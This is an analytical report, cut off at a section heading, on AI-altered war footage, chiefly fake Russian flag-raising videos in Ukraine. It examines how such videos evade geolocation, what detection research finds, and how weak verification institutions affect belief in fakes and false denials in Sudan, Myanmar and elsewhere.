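Russian soldiers began staging captures on video before AI was involved. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) reports that since at least September 2025 they have slipped into places they did not hold and raised flags as conspicuously as they could. Ukraine's National Guard said that around the town of Dobropillia, Russian infantrymen crept into the outskirts of villages in pairs merely to film themselves with a flag, and that Ukrainian forces then killed them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026).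 By December 2025 ISW was describing staged flag-raisings as a way to simulate progress, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2025). The videos are authentic footage of soldiers with flags in the villages named, but the claim that Russia controls those villages is false.

AI made it unnecessary to send the soldier. *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026) relays a description of the procedure from a Russian war blogger who calls himself Admin. An operator flies a Mavic, a small commercial drone, over the village and films a short video. Somebody then uses AI to add a Russian soldier waving a flag. The result is AI-altered footage, although news reports often call it a deepfake.

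Sources in Ukraine's military command told BBC News Ukraine in September 2026 that infiltration was still the main tactic. They said Russian units turned to AI when they could not get even a small assault group into a settlement, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026).

Geolocation can't catch the alteration because it establishes only where the camera was pointing. An analyst who concludes from a flag video that Russia holds a village also assumes that the soldier stood there and that his side could keep him there. The second assumption is wrong if he was an infiltrator who died an hour after waving the flag. If AI added him to real drone footage of the village, the first is wrong too, but every roof still matches the satellite image.

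The method works well against recycled footage, since a clip from another town fails the comparison. An altered clip passes about as reliably as a genuine one. In symbols, the ratio

P(match | genuine video) / P(match | altered video)

is close to 1, so finding a match leaves the odds that the video is genuine where they were. The danger is that a precise location looks like confirmation of the whole scene. ISW found that some Russian bloggers had attached maps or reference points to altered videos, apparently to help others geolocate them.

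ISW therefore advises checkers to concentrate on the soldiers and flags. These are harder to check than the altered building in the Burmese town of Shwe Kokko, which investigators could compare with older pictures. There are no older pictures to compare for a soldier who supposedly appeared for ten seconds. An analyst can look for other footage from that day or ask troops in the area, but those troops belong to one of the two sides making claims.

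### Thirty-five suspected videos

ISW's September study counts at least 35 videos from June to August 2026 that its analysts suspected had been altered with AI: eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software rated at least ten of these, with high confidence, as altered. The videos featured at least ten Russian regiments and brigades.

Four examples from ISW and the Financial Times show that the alterations were often visible. The New Voice of Ukraine summarises the Financial Times report, which includes the Dobropillia video.

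| Place claimed | Posted in 2026 | What looked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bilyi Kolodyaz, Kharkiv region | July | The soldier is improbably tall and suddenly disappears |
| Mykolaipillya, Donetsk region | August | The flag melts into a roof |
| Dolynka, Zaporizhzhia region | August | The soldiers' proportions are wrong |
| Dobropillia, Donetsk region | October | The flag is suddenly attached to the pole by its opposite edge |

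Ruslan Leviev, head of the Conflict Intelligence Team, an independent group of Russian investigators, examined the Dobropillia video. He ruled out compression and camera faults as explanations for the flag and concluded that "without question, this fragment was fabricated". His verdict is valuable because he works for neither army and because he considered the ordinary causes that viewers of the Burmese confession had overlooked.

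In other videos ISW describes, sudden zooms and pans keep the soldier in view only briefly, and cuts join a close-up of a man with a flag to a wide view of a settlement, so that the two seem to show the same place. Some montages mix altered scenes with authentic ones. A forger could join a close-up to an unrelated landscape without AI, and checkers would have similar trouble verifying it.

The true number of AI-altered videos could fall outside the range of ten to 35. ISW thinks it is probably higher because the software sometimes misses alterations that a trained observer can easily see, which is consistent with the poor results of such tools elsewhere. But the software can also wrongly label authentic videos as altered, and ISW does not name the products or give their error rates. Some of the 25 or so videos without a high-confidence rating may be authentic, since a real infiltrator filmed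 by a shaky drone can also look strange. ISW does not say how many flag videos Russian sources posted in total, so the share altered with AI is unknown.

The monthly increase is weak evidence of growth. ISW dates its first AI-altered flag video to 11 June, so the June count effectively covers fewer days, and analysts who know about a trick will look for it more carefully. That date is also hard to reconcile with ISW's 11 May assessment, which already described a growing number of AI-generated flag-raisings "in multiple areas along the frontline", as quoted by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The discrepancy may arise because the May assessment covers generated footage, while the September study covers mostly altered footage.

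One of the May videos seemed to show soldiers of Ukraine's 81st Brigade surrendering and raising a Russian flag in the village of Pyskunivka. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation said that AI had generated the footage, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall*. The Center speaks for one of the warring parties, but a later Russian statement indirectly supports its claim. On 27 August, more than three months after the video supposedly showed the flag being raised, Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, announced that his forces had seized Pyskunivka. Detection software also rated several scenes in the August footage from the village as altered.

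The software attributed the videos it flagged to Sora and to Seedance, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and reportedly planned to end developers' access on 24 September. ISW expected Russian sources to move to Seedance or other models, and the practice continued. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a clip of 15 November that ISW cited as AI-doctored. The clip shows an artillery strike rather than a flag, and was presented as Russian artillery hitting a target in Druzhkivka.

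### Units, bloggers and the ministry

ISW concludes that several Russian military bloggers and some units altered the footage on their own initiative, and that this was not a standard or centrally organised practice. It suggests that units may have wanted to convince their superiors that they had met deadlines, or to make exaggerated claims more credible to the public.

The record of the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade fits this interpretation. A blogger known as Voin DV credited the brigade with taking seven settlements more than ten kilometres ahead of the actual Russian front line, and mentioned it in several suspected videos. In March, before the series began, the Ukrainian military observer Kostyantyn Mashovets reported that the brigade's own army command had investigated it and found that it exaggerated how much ground it held. ISW infers that the blogger was helping the brigade hide its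 failures. The pattern is suggestive, but nobody has published an order or a message that connects the brigade to the altered videos.

Higher institutions did distribute some of the footage. The official channel of the 3rd Combined Arms Army posted at least two suspected videos, and the Defence Ministry reposted several despite obvious flaws. ISW also writes that Russian sources used the videos in a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both descriptions could be right if units made the videos for their own reasons and the ministry found them useful. But the reposts don't prove that the ministry knowingly posted fakes, because an official who receives a video from a regiment with a report of a captured village may believe both.

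The videos were also closely timed to political claims. On 3 July, Putin announced at a televised meeting with commanders that Russia had taken Kostiantynivka, a city in the Donetsk region. Russian sources posted at least four suspected or confirmed AI-altered flag videos from the city on that day and the next. On 4 July, Putin stressed the capture in a call with President Trump, according to Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov. Russian forces still did not hold the whole city two months later (ISW, 2026). A false claim of capture therefore reached a foreign head of state during negotiations over the war, but it came directly from Putin, and there is no sign that Trump saw the videos or that they affected what he believed.

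On 12 August Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had liberated 26 settlements in an offensive near Oleksandrivka. Two days later a Russian source disputed this with footage that supposedly showed Russian soldiers still holding several of them. Detection software rated the scenes in six places as altered. ISW does not report changing its map because of the footage, and it assessed that at the end of August Ukraine still controlled most of the settlements in the suspected videos.

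### Deceived commanders

Most propaganda targets the enemy, the home public or foreigners. An altered video of a soldier with a flag may also deceive the soldier's own army headquarters. This would be a different kind of harm, because a general who wrongly believes he holds a village will give orders on that basis.

Russian officers did not need AI to lie about their progress. In December 2025, ISW (2025) described a "pervasive culture of lying" in the Russian military. That month, officers at a command post briefed Putin on the alleged capture of three towns and a village. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Dec. 26-29, 2025* (2025) says the statements were probably meant to impress Trump before he met Zelensky. In June 2026, a Ukrainian general, Oleksandr Bakulin, said that Russian commanders had reported Kostiantynivka captured while the fighting continued, according to RBC-Ukraine.

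An anonymous source told the Financial Times how a false report passes up the chain of command. An officer brags to his colonel, the colonel to a general, and so on up to the commander-in-chief. By the time the news arrives, the troops are already retreating, but headquarters orders them to hold the ground and take the next objective. The source was speaking about false reports in general, with or without video.

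AI could make the problem worse by supplying evidence for the lie. A headquarters that distrusts written reports can demand footage, and until recently a battalion could supply it only by getting at least one man into the village. Now the battalion can use AI to insert a soldier into the footage without risking any of its men. Three pieces of evidence suggest that this has happened, but each is weak in some respect.

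The earliest case concerns the video of an improbably tall soldier in Bilyi Kolodyaz. The blogger who posted it on 27 July 2026 credited the capture to the 127th Motorised Rifle Regiment. Three days later, a Telegram channel that follows Russia's Northern Grouping of Forces claimed that the group's commander, Yevgeny Nikiforov, had dismissed the regiment's commander and one of its battalion commanders. ISW at one point treats the punishment as established, but it cites only this channel. The regiment had other failures that might explain its commander's dismissal, including an unsuccessful assault that the Ukrainian army reported in April.

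Even if the dismissals took place, they do not show that Nikiforov had believed the video. Russian and Ukrainian sources had been ridiculing it, and he may have acted because of the embarrassment. Another Russian blogger, Anatoliy Radov, suggested that the original footage came from a private chat used by the unit's commander and was altered later, which leaves open who altered it. A later Defence Ministry claim also makes it hard to see the dismissals as part of a campaign for honesty. About a week after the video appeared, and a few days after the reported dismissals, the ministry announced that Russia had taken Bilyi Kolodyaz. Ukraine's general staff said that Russian troops were still ten kilometres away. The case is modest evidence that a commander lost his job over an altered video, but very little evidence that the video deceived his superiors.

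On 5 December 2026, the military analyst Rob Lee said that the Russian command had recently removed a regiment commander in the Dobropillia area for presenting AI-manipulated videos to his superiors as proof of advances that had not occurred. Lee made the claim under his own name, unlike the anonymous channel in July, but the published reports name neither the commander nor the regiment. ISW treated the dismissal as unconfirmed and said that, if true, it might be part of an effort at reform or an isolated case. No Russian official had commented, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Commander Reportedly Fired After AI-Faked Battlefield “Victories”*. Lee's report is credible but unconfirmed, and it leaves unclear whether anyone acted on the false claims before the deception was discovered.

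The most serious claim comes from Admin, the blogger who described the drone method. According to Rydman, he wrote in October that the false information starts in a battalion and reaches the regiment's commander, who passes it on without knowing it is a lie. He said headquarters then plans as if Russia controls the area, and soldiers who go there suffer heavy losses. Admin supports the Russian war effort, so he was not trying to flatter Ukraine. He also said that after he shared an official claim that Russia had captured a village, soldiers at the front wrote to tell him that Ukrainians were still there.

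That example confirms that official claims can be false, but it does not involve an altered video or show that anybody died because of one. He names no unit, date or attack, and his account reached readers abroad through a British military historian's summary on X. Establishing the claim would require evidence that a particular video reached a headquarters, that an order relied on it, and that the troops who carried out the order met Ukrainians they had not expected. None of the published accounts provides this evidence.

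Other Russian bloggers have described the risk in ways that don't depend on AI. According to ISW, one with ties to the Kremlin pointed out in September that an army cannot call for strikes on a place it claims to hold, and that neighbouring units may plan their operations around the false front line. The false report itself causes both problems, and a video only makes it harder for a sceptical officer to reject.

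Many senior officers may not have been deceived. They can order their own drone flights, and they hear about the same mocking posts as everyone else. People familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Putin's demand for breakthroughs at any cost gives field commanders a reason to invent them. The same pressure gives every officer above them a reason not to check. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the newspaper that the Kremlin faces no pressure at home to withdraw such claims. If senior officers were not deceived, the videos help those who already prefer favourable reports, and better detection software would change little.

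ISW wrote on 15 November that Moscow was relying on fabricated reports from the front to press its maximum demands in peace talks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin uses fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in Ukraine talks* (2026). It is not known whether Putin believes the reports or merely repeats them. On 1 September he described his understanding of the battlefield as "quite objective".

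### Accusations against Ukrainian footage

Russia has made the same accusation against Ukraine. On 18 July 2026, two weeks after Putin announced the capture of Kostiantynivka, the Russian Defence Ministry said that a Ukrainian video of a flag going up on a building in the city was AI-generated. According to the state broadcaster RT, the ministry's reasons were that a figure in a window moves unnaturally, the flag behaves oddly, and three Ukrainian soldiers stay motionless and do not open their mouths during the spoken message.

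These are the same kinds of clues that analysts have cited against Russian videos, so they cannot be dismissed merely because a warring party offered them, but they are not conclusive. The soldiers' mouths may stay closed because they are posing while a recorded message plays over the picture. The ministry also called the video staged, which is a different accusation, since real people can stage a scene without AI. Ukrainian troops were still fighting in the city, so the event was possible, but that does not authenticate the footage. Without a published independent analysis, the video is best classed as undetermined. If it was authentic and the ministry knew this, the ministry was trying to exploit the liar's dividend to protect Putin's claim.

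Ukrainian officers have responded to false claims of capture by filming themselves in the places concerned. After Russia claimed to have captured the city of Kupyansk and then a nearby town, an officer posted videos of himself walking through the town. Russians said the videos were AI-generated, according to RFE/RL's *'Not AI'*. In September 2026 Ukraine's 21st Mechanised Brigade responded to the claimed capture of Mohrytsia, a village in the Sumy region, with a video from one of its streets. Komandiry Provala, a Russian-language website that campaigns against Russian commanders, described the exchange and added that a picture of a flag doesn't prove control of a settlement.

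The same caution applies to the replies. A video of a Ukrainian officer in a street shows at most that he was there, and the Ukrainians might have slipped in for a few minutes, as the Russians had done elsewhere. But proving a capture requires showing that Russian troops can stay, so a Ukrainian who can walk about in the open goes a long way towards refuting the claim that Russia securely holds the town, even if the town is contested.

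Filmed proof of presence is still video, so anyone who thinks AI can insert a soldier into footage can say the same of an officer. A well-known officer, a long unbroken shot and footage from several phones would make the accusation harder to sustain. Satellite images might help where there are visible changes on the ground, although ISW warns that forgers could alter the images too. In the summer of 2026, Google added an AI tool to Google Earth that changed satellite images according to written instructions, and users posted altered images of military sites that they said they had made with it. ISW expected Russian sources to exploit such tools but did not report a case of them doing so.

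The reply that worked best came from Svyatohirsk, a town north of Slovyansk. Putin claimed on 1 September 2026 that Russian forces had seized it, and on 5 September a Russian source published a mix of old and doctored footage to support the claim. A Russian blogger denied the same day that Russian troops were anywhere near the town. On 7 September Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, posted a video of himself speaking calmly in Svyatohirsk, which he called part of Ukraine's rear area. ISW assessed that the nearest Russian positions had been 13 kilometres away even before Ukraine's latest counterattacks.

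This time, the prominent blogger with Kremlin ties who had listed how false reports harm operations acknowledged that Biletskyi's video clearly showed Ukrainian control. He had probably known the position at the front already, and the video gave him an occasion to admit it. He added that the Russian command should have realised how easily the Ukrainians could disprove the claim.

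## Do weak verification institutions change the effect?

Where verification institutions are weak, corrections tend to come much later. Brigadier General Biletskyi refuted the claimed capture of Svyatohirsk by talking to a camera in the town. That worked because his troops held the place, people could watch the video, and enough of them believed him. In Sudan or Myanmar, at least one of those conditions is usually missing. Nobody has shown that people in places with weak institutions believe more fakes, and there are some signs that they disbelieve more authentic material instead.

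### The parts of verification capacity

Verification capacity has at least six parts, and a country can be strong in some and weak in others.

The most useful verification institution is probably an official source that people can reach and trust. Ukraine had one in March 2022, when its president answered the forged surrender within half an hour. Sudan has two rival authorities, and institutions on the army's side have spread synthetic media themselves. Myanmar's government could have confirmed a minister's confession, but it was holding him prisoner, and in 2026 its Information Ministry released pictures with AI watermarks. Burkina Faso's state television disowned a forged newscast about sending troops to Iran, but the government also benefits from fakes that flatter its leader.

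Sudan has lost most of its independent media. The Sudanese Journalists Syndicate told the Thomson Foundation that the war had closed the newspapers, 36 radio stations and 21 television stations, and that 80% of journalists had lost their jobs. One of its officials said that Sudanese journalists lack the means to expose disinformation in time. Three separate information systems remain: the army's, the RSF's, and a loose network of civilians who try to stay independent of both. A correction in one may never reach people who follow another. Ukraine's press, by contrast, kept working through the invasion. Myanmar falls between the two. In 2021, the people sharing a detection score had no expert to ask, but in 2026 DVB and Myanmar Witness could identify problems in the official demolition pictures.

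Sudan also has very few fact-checkers. Mohamed reports that Beam Reports is the only Sudanese organisation in Meta's fact-checking programme, which adds a "False" label and a correction to posts that fact-checkers find to be false. Beam Reports' articles reach far fewer people than the fakes do, and readers often accuse Sudanese fact-checkers of bias. Ukraine has well-established fact-checking groups such as StopFake and a state centre that issues rebuttals, although the centre speaks for one side in the war. In the Sahel, outsiders have done much of the fact-checking. British fact-checkers exposed the 25-minute speech attributed to Captain Traoré, and French broadcasters investigated the network that forged newsreaders' voices. Traoré's admirers have an obvious reason to ignore French broadcasters, even when their reporting is accurate.

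Platforms need staff who know the language and the politics. Mohamed's interviewees found X less cooperative than Meta or YouTube, and said that platforms in general understand too little about Sudan to moderate content about it on their own. According to the Thomson Foundation, propagandists on Facebook often use regional dialect or euphemisms to avoid detection. A digital rights expert told its researchers that X now relies on Community Notes, which "aren't even present" in the region. Notes can be missing in large markets too, as they were from the two most popular posts of the forged Pakistani admission.

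Low internet access means that fewer people see a fake, but also that someone who hears about one from a neighbour can't look up the correction. Fact-checks mostly don't spread by word of mouth as easily as rumours do. Fewer than a third of Sudanese are online, much as in Niger, and whichever armed group holds an area of Sudan controls the Starlink satellite terminals there.

### Detection tools and local languages

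Verification also depends on detection tools that work on local speech and on the files people actually receive. When someone gets a suspicious voice message in Sudanese Arabic, the tool's developers may never have trained it on that dialect, and the messaging app has compressed the file, which makes manipulation harder to detect.

In several tests, detectors did worse on languages that were scarce in their training data. Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the SEA Gap*, found that detectors trained mainly on English failed to generalize to South-East Asian speech, and that adding speech from the region to the training data helped. Their dataset covers Tamil, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, but not Burmese. In *AT-ADD* (2026), a detection contest with 58 languages, the five best systems averaged 81.66% on languages with little training data and 86.83% on the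 others, though the best system scored almost the same on both.

Other results don't fit a simple split between rich and poor countries. *DeepFense* (2026) compares 23 languages and found that German was the hardest for every system trained on one particular collection, with error rates of 29% to 36%. One family of models had trouble with Swahili, while two others had almost none. In *BabelFake* (2026), no language was consistently harder across detectors. Performance seems to depend mostly on the training recordings and the model. Speakers of a neglected language are more likely to get a detector that works poorly for them, but because of how it was built and trained, not because their language is harder to protect.

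For *ArFake* (2025), Elsetohy, Ehab and colleagues trained a detector on seven Arabic dialects and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each dialect. Accuracy ranged from 88.45% to 93.51%, compared with almost 97% when the training data included every dialect. Sudanese was not among the eight, but if it behaves like the others, a detector not trained on Sudanese speech would lose several percentage points of accuracy and still be right most of the time.

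Poor sound quality can hinder the detection of fake audio more than an unfamiliar dialect does. Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek (2026), in *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026*, describe an Arabic-language contest that tested the two separately. It measured the equal error rate, which is a tool's error rate when it is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among authentic clips. The organisers' standard system had an equal error rate of 14.54% on the dialect test and 27.11% on degraded audio. The researchers' combined system cut these to 1.96% and 1.04%.

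If 5% of suspect clips are fake, as in the earlier illustration for Myanmar, a clip flagged by a tool with a 27.11% error rate has about a 12% chance of being fake. With a 1.04% error rate, the chance is about 83%.

Most of the improvement came from degrading the training audio. One of the team's detectors had an error rate of 17.32% on degraded audio. When the researchers trained the same model on the same Arabic clips with added distortion, noise and echo, the error rate fell to 1.83%. This method requires no extra recordings of a rare dialect. But the combined system scores each file relative to the others in a large batch, so a fact-checker with a single voice message could not use it in the form the team tested. The detector trained on unaltered clips had an error rate of only 0.04% on familiar material, so a newsroom may learn very little from a vendor's accuracy figure.

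Detection tools can also create false doubt. In *AUDDT* (2025), one detector classified 82% of authentic recordings as fake after software had enhanced the speech. If someone used AI to clean up a noisy phone recording of a real order to commit an atrocity, a detector could therefore wrongly label it a voice clone.

Compression also weakens video detection tools, though the size of the loss varies. In *Celeb-DF++* (2025), moderate compression lowered detection by 2.2% on average and heavy compression by 7.5%, much less than the near-total failure that Liang and colleagues found in one family of detectors. *LITE* (2026) still describes reliable detection under real-world conditions as an open problem.

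### Three explanations

Where verification institutions are weak, people might believe more fakes because nobody debunks them in time. If so, people in Khartoum should be more likely to believe a forgery than people in Kyiv, even if they support neither side.

Weak verification might instead make people doubt more authentic material, because those who can't check recordings may decide to trust none of them. If so, politicians in weak states should often get away with claiming that real recordings are AI-generated.

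Political loyalty may instead determine whether people believe a recording, with verification capacity mattering little. Supporters would accept recordings that help their side and reject those that hurt it. The two camps in any country should then disagree about the same recording, and belief should differ more between camps than between countries.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they are easy to confuse, as the comments on X from Sudan showed. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure belief in both fake and authentic recordings, including some of each that flatter the listener's side and some that embarrass it. No study from a fragile state has done this.

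Mohamed favours loyalty as the explanation for Sudan. The paper also discusses a rival view from research on false news, that people are lazy rather than biased and would judge better if they thought harder. The comments under the forged Burhan recording count somewhat against this view, since some people put effort into reconciling the recording with their support for the army. Mohamed does not think the comments are enough to reject it.

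### What the experiments found

Mohamed contrasts the Sudanese comments with a 2020 British experiment that left more people uncertain than deceived. The British team showed 2,005 adults one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama calls Donald Trump an insulting name. Two versions, 4 and 26 seconds long, left out the ending, which shows that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice. The third was the full video. The team then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

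| Version | Believed the insult | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full, with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The short versions did not deceive more people than the full one, but they left eight or nine more people in every hundred unsure. Unsure people also reported less trust in news on social media, by 0.175 points on a four-step scale. The team multiplied this by the increase in uncertainty to estimate the deepfake's indirect effect on trust:

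0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015.

The effect is very small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the result on uncertainty. The team randomly assigned the videos but could not randomly assign uncertainty, so people who answered "I don't know" may differ from others in ways that also affect trust. The team found that trust before the experiment had no significant relation to uncertainty, which rules out one such difference. The experiment also lacked a comparison group that saw no deepfake. The word "ever" in the question may have inflated the number of unsure answers, since nobody can know what Obama says in private.

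The main experiments on false denials come from the United States. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five studies with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal over an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake.

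The invented responses used two strategies. One stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other blamed political opponents and invited supporters to rally. The table shows how much more support politicians had when they responded than when they did not, for the two studies that used both text and video. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists regard 0.1 as small and 0.2 as medium.

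| Strategy | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Rally supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

False denials reduced opposition to a politician when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly failed when it was shown on video. In the 2021 text group, 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who claimed the story was misinformation. These claims did not generally reduce trust in the media, and their effect on belief in the scandal was mixed. Some participants may have backed the politician without believing the denial.

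Two details weaken the contrast between text and video. The politician denied a story in the text case but alleged a deepfake in the video case, and the second claim may be harder to accept. The 2022 study also found one gain against video. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%, and an election had just taken place, but the researchers could not say whether either explained the change. The usual explanation also assumes that people readily believe what they see, as Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out, and that assumption was safer in 2021 than it is now. They call the video results inconclusive.

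The evidence from conflict-affected countries is much thinner and includes no comparable experiment. It consists of two studies on Sudan, the Beam Reports survey about Hemedti's supposed death and Mohamed's comparison of comments on X, and one on Ukraine, Twomey and colleagues' analysis of tweets, which left out posts in Ukrainian and Russian. None of these studies randomly assigned people to see a fake, a denial or a correction, so none can show what effect seeing one had.

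### How far the results carry over

These effects would probably differ in size during a war, because a Sudanese family that could lose its home by misjudging a recorded threat has far more at stake than an American deciding whether to forgive an insensitive remark. Higher stakes could make people check recordings more carefully, or flee first and check later, as many did in Khartoum North. The experiments don't show which is more common.

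The rallying strategy seems the most likely to transfer, and it may well be stronger in a civil war, where supporters have more reason to defend their side than American partisans do. The contrast between text and video may matter too. If denials work best against evidence people have not seen, an army accused of a massacre benefits when few people can watch the video, as in Sudan. This is an inference from American data that nobody has tested in Sudan. The American studies also did not test audio on its own, although voice recordings caused several of the best-known disputes in Sudan.

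In another American experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the gain from a false denial. But the researchers could ensure that participants saw the fact-check, whereas in Sudan a correction has to reach people, who then have to trust whoever wrote it.

The British experiment also gives reason not to expect too much from verification capacity. Only 35 of the 2,005 participants (1.7%) said they had looked for more information after watching the video. Nearly all participants could have checked within a minute, since Britain has a free press and almost universal internet access, but they had little reason to. Still, good institutions may help mainly by putting corrections in front of people who would never look for them.

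### The cases side by side

The capacity ratings in this table are rough judgments based on the six parts above, and they apply to the people who most needed the correction. "None" under measured belief means there is no known useful survey or count of believers.

| Case | Authentic or fake | Capacity | Time to correction | Measured belief | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon: president's address, 2018–19 | Authentic | Weak | 7–8 months, until he appeared in public | None | Coup plotters cited his condition, not a forgery |
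| Myanmar: minister's confession, 2021 | Authentic, some doubt about the sound | Weak | Days for expert doubts, about 4 months for a tentative verdict | None | The prosecution continued |
| Ukraine: Zelensky's surrender, 2022 | Deepfake | Strong | Half an hour | None | None known |
| Russia: Putin's emergency address, 2023 | Fake, probably AI | Strong official channels | Same day | None | None known |
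| Sudan: al-Bashir's voice, 2023 | Voice clone | Weak | 5–6 weeks | None | None established |
| Sudan: Hemedti's recordings, 2023 | Authentic | Weak | About 9 months, until a reported meeting abroad | 47.4% of 378 viewers disbelieved or were unsure | No clear effect on his forces |
| Sudan: Ardol's denial, 2023 | Authentic recording, false denial | Weak | Commenters objected in their replies | 2 of 105 commenters accepted the denial | None known |
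| Sudan: Burhan's order, 2024 | Voice clone | Weak | Unknown | Between 10 and about 34 of 106 commenters accepted it | None known |
| India: Pakistani admission of losses, 2025 | Deepfake | Mixed | About a day | None | Newspapers repeated it, then withdrew or rewrote their reports |
| Burkina Faso: Traoré's long speech, 2025 | Deepfake | Weak | The earliest known copy carried a label | None | None known |
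| Côte d'Ivoire: invented coup, 2025 | Mostly recycled footage | Mixed | Hours to 3 days | None | No coup or unrest |
| Russian army: flag videos, 2026 | AI-altered footage | Strong equipment, weak incentives to check | Days among bloggers, unknown inside the army | None | Reported dismissals, alleged deaths unconfirmed |

The clearest pattern is that corrections took longer where verification capacity was weak. Where it was strong, someone responded within hours. In Gabon, Myanmar and two of the Sudanese cases, a convincing response took weeks or months. For example, the cloned al-Bashir recordings began in late August 2023, and the BBC exposed them on 5 October. All these times understate the delay, because they measure when a correction first existed, not when most of the audience saw it.

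The claim that weak verification capacity makes people believe more fakes has not been properly tested, because all the usable measurements of belief come from Sudan and there is no figure from a strong state to compare them with. The Sudanese figures don't suggest unusual credulity, though. Even on the most generous count of believers, about two thirds of the commenters rejected the forged order or did not clearly accept it.

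The idea that weak capacity increases doubt about authentic material has more support. The longest-lasting perceived deepfakes in the table, in Gabon, Myanmar and Sudan, all come from places where people had no trusted way to check. But none of the men shown could settle the matter the way Zelensky did, because Bongo was ill abroad, Phyo Min Thein was a prisoner and Hemedti was in hiding. A leader who vanished for months might cause similar rumours even in a country with excellent newspapers. People in Gabon and Myanmar also had good reasons, unrelated to AI, to distrust their governments.

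False suspicion is common in strong states too, as the Western tweets about Putin's microphone showed. Weak institutions probably let this kind of doubt last longer rather than create it.

The consequences column shows no difference between strong and weak states. No fake in either group clearly caused a coup, a surrender or an attack.

### Cases that fit badly

Ardol blamed AI in a country with hardly any working newspapers, when many people already believed that Hemedti's recordings were fake, but almost no commenter accepted his excuse. His case counts against the expectation that liars can easily get away with false denials in weak states.

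Loyalty is the most natural explanation. Mohamed classed 23.4% of the reasons people gave as calls for Ardol to take responsibility and 16.4% as distrust of him. Another 5.5% were that he was too unimportant for anyone to fake his voice. People who already disliked Ardol had no motive to give him the benefit of the doubt, whereas many people who doubted Hemedti's recordings wanted Hemedti dead.

But the largest group of commenters argued that AI could not produce such a conversation. One specialist Mohamed interviewed thought that Sudanese people overestimate AI because they have had limited exposure to it, which would make false denials more convincing. These commenters underestimated it instead, though a similar denial might convince more people now that voice cloning has improved.

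Loyalty doesn't explain every judgment either. The commenter who noticed a satellite navigation device in the background of Ardol's conversation was weighing evidence, though some of the people who rejected the forged Burhan recording may have been right by accident. The proportion of people in Sudan who judge recordings in each way is unknown.

Nobody has confirmed that the altered flag videos deceived Russia's generals. If they did, the cause was pressure to report success rather than a shortage of tools, since Russia is a strong state. The ability to verify videos therefore depends on the organisation as much as on the country, and an army headquarters in a powerful state can be worse at it than a few bloggers.

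Several Indian newsrooms published the fabricated Pakistani admission even though they could consult fact-checkers and a huge English-language press. They were in a hurry, and the story suited their readers. Residents of Abidjan, by contrast, did not need a fact-checker because they could see for themselves what was happening. Verification institutions matter most when people can't observe an event directly, as with a leader's health, a voice on the telephone or an air battle at night.

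None of the three explanations accounts very well for the fans who knew that AI had made Traoré's speeches and liked them anyway. Faster verification would not have helped, because these fans were not mistaken about where the speeches came from.

### Why the record can mislead

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed, and people notice fakes that are clumsy or dramatic. This distorts the comparison between countries because weak states also have fewer people looking for fakes.

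Suppose forgers release 100 fakes in each of two countries, one with strong verification institutions and one with weak ones, and 10 succeed in each. In the strong state, investigators find 90 of the fakes, including 8 of the successes. In the weak state, they find only the 20 crudest, including 1 success. The recorded success rate would be about 9% in the strong state and 5% in the weak one, so the weak state would look safer even though the true rate is 10% in both. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a few very realistic fakes could do harm if they were well targeted at a critical moment. A small team of fact-checkers is most likely to miss fakes of this kind.

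Coups create the opposite distortion. A country with one coup attempt every two years has about a 1% chance of an attempt in any given week, compared with about 0.01% in a country with one every 200 years. An attempt in the week after a disputed video is therefore about a hundred times as likely in the unstable country, even if videos have no effect. A crisis can also produce both the disputed video and the coup attempt, as probably happened in Gabon.

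Retelling then makes such coincidences look like causes. Schiff and colleagues list Gabon among the most worrying cases and write that a deepfake allegation "helped to spur" the coup attempt, although the soldiers never made that allegation. Their experiments don't depend on the example, but anyone who judged the evidence by how often scholars cite Gabon would badly overestimate it.

The countries also differ in too many ways for twelve cases to show which difference matters. Sudan has weak media, little internet access, a civil war, deep distrust of officials and strong loyalties, and Ukraine differs from it in nearly all of these respects.

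A better test would play authentic and fake recordings to supporters of both sides in a country like Sudan, and give a randomly chosen half of the listeners a prompt correction from a source they know. If verification capacity matters, the correction should improve people's judgment even when it hurts their own side. Mohamed proposes controlled trials of this general kind and adds that researchers would have to keep the synthetic recordings from spreading. That might be the hardest part of the study in a country where people readily share recordings in WhatsApp groups.

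## Responses tried so far and the laws of war

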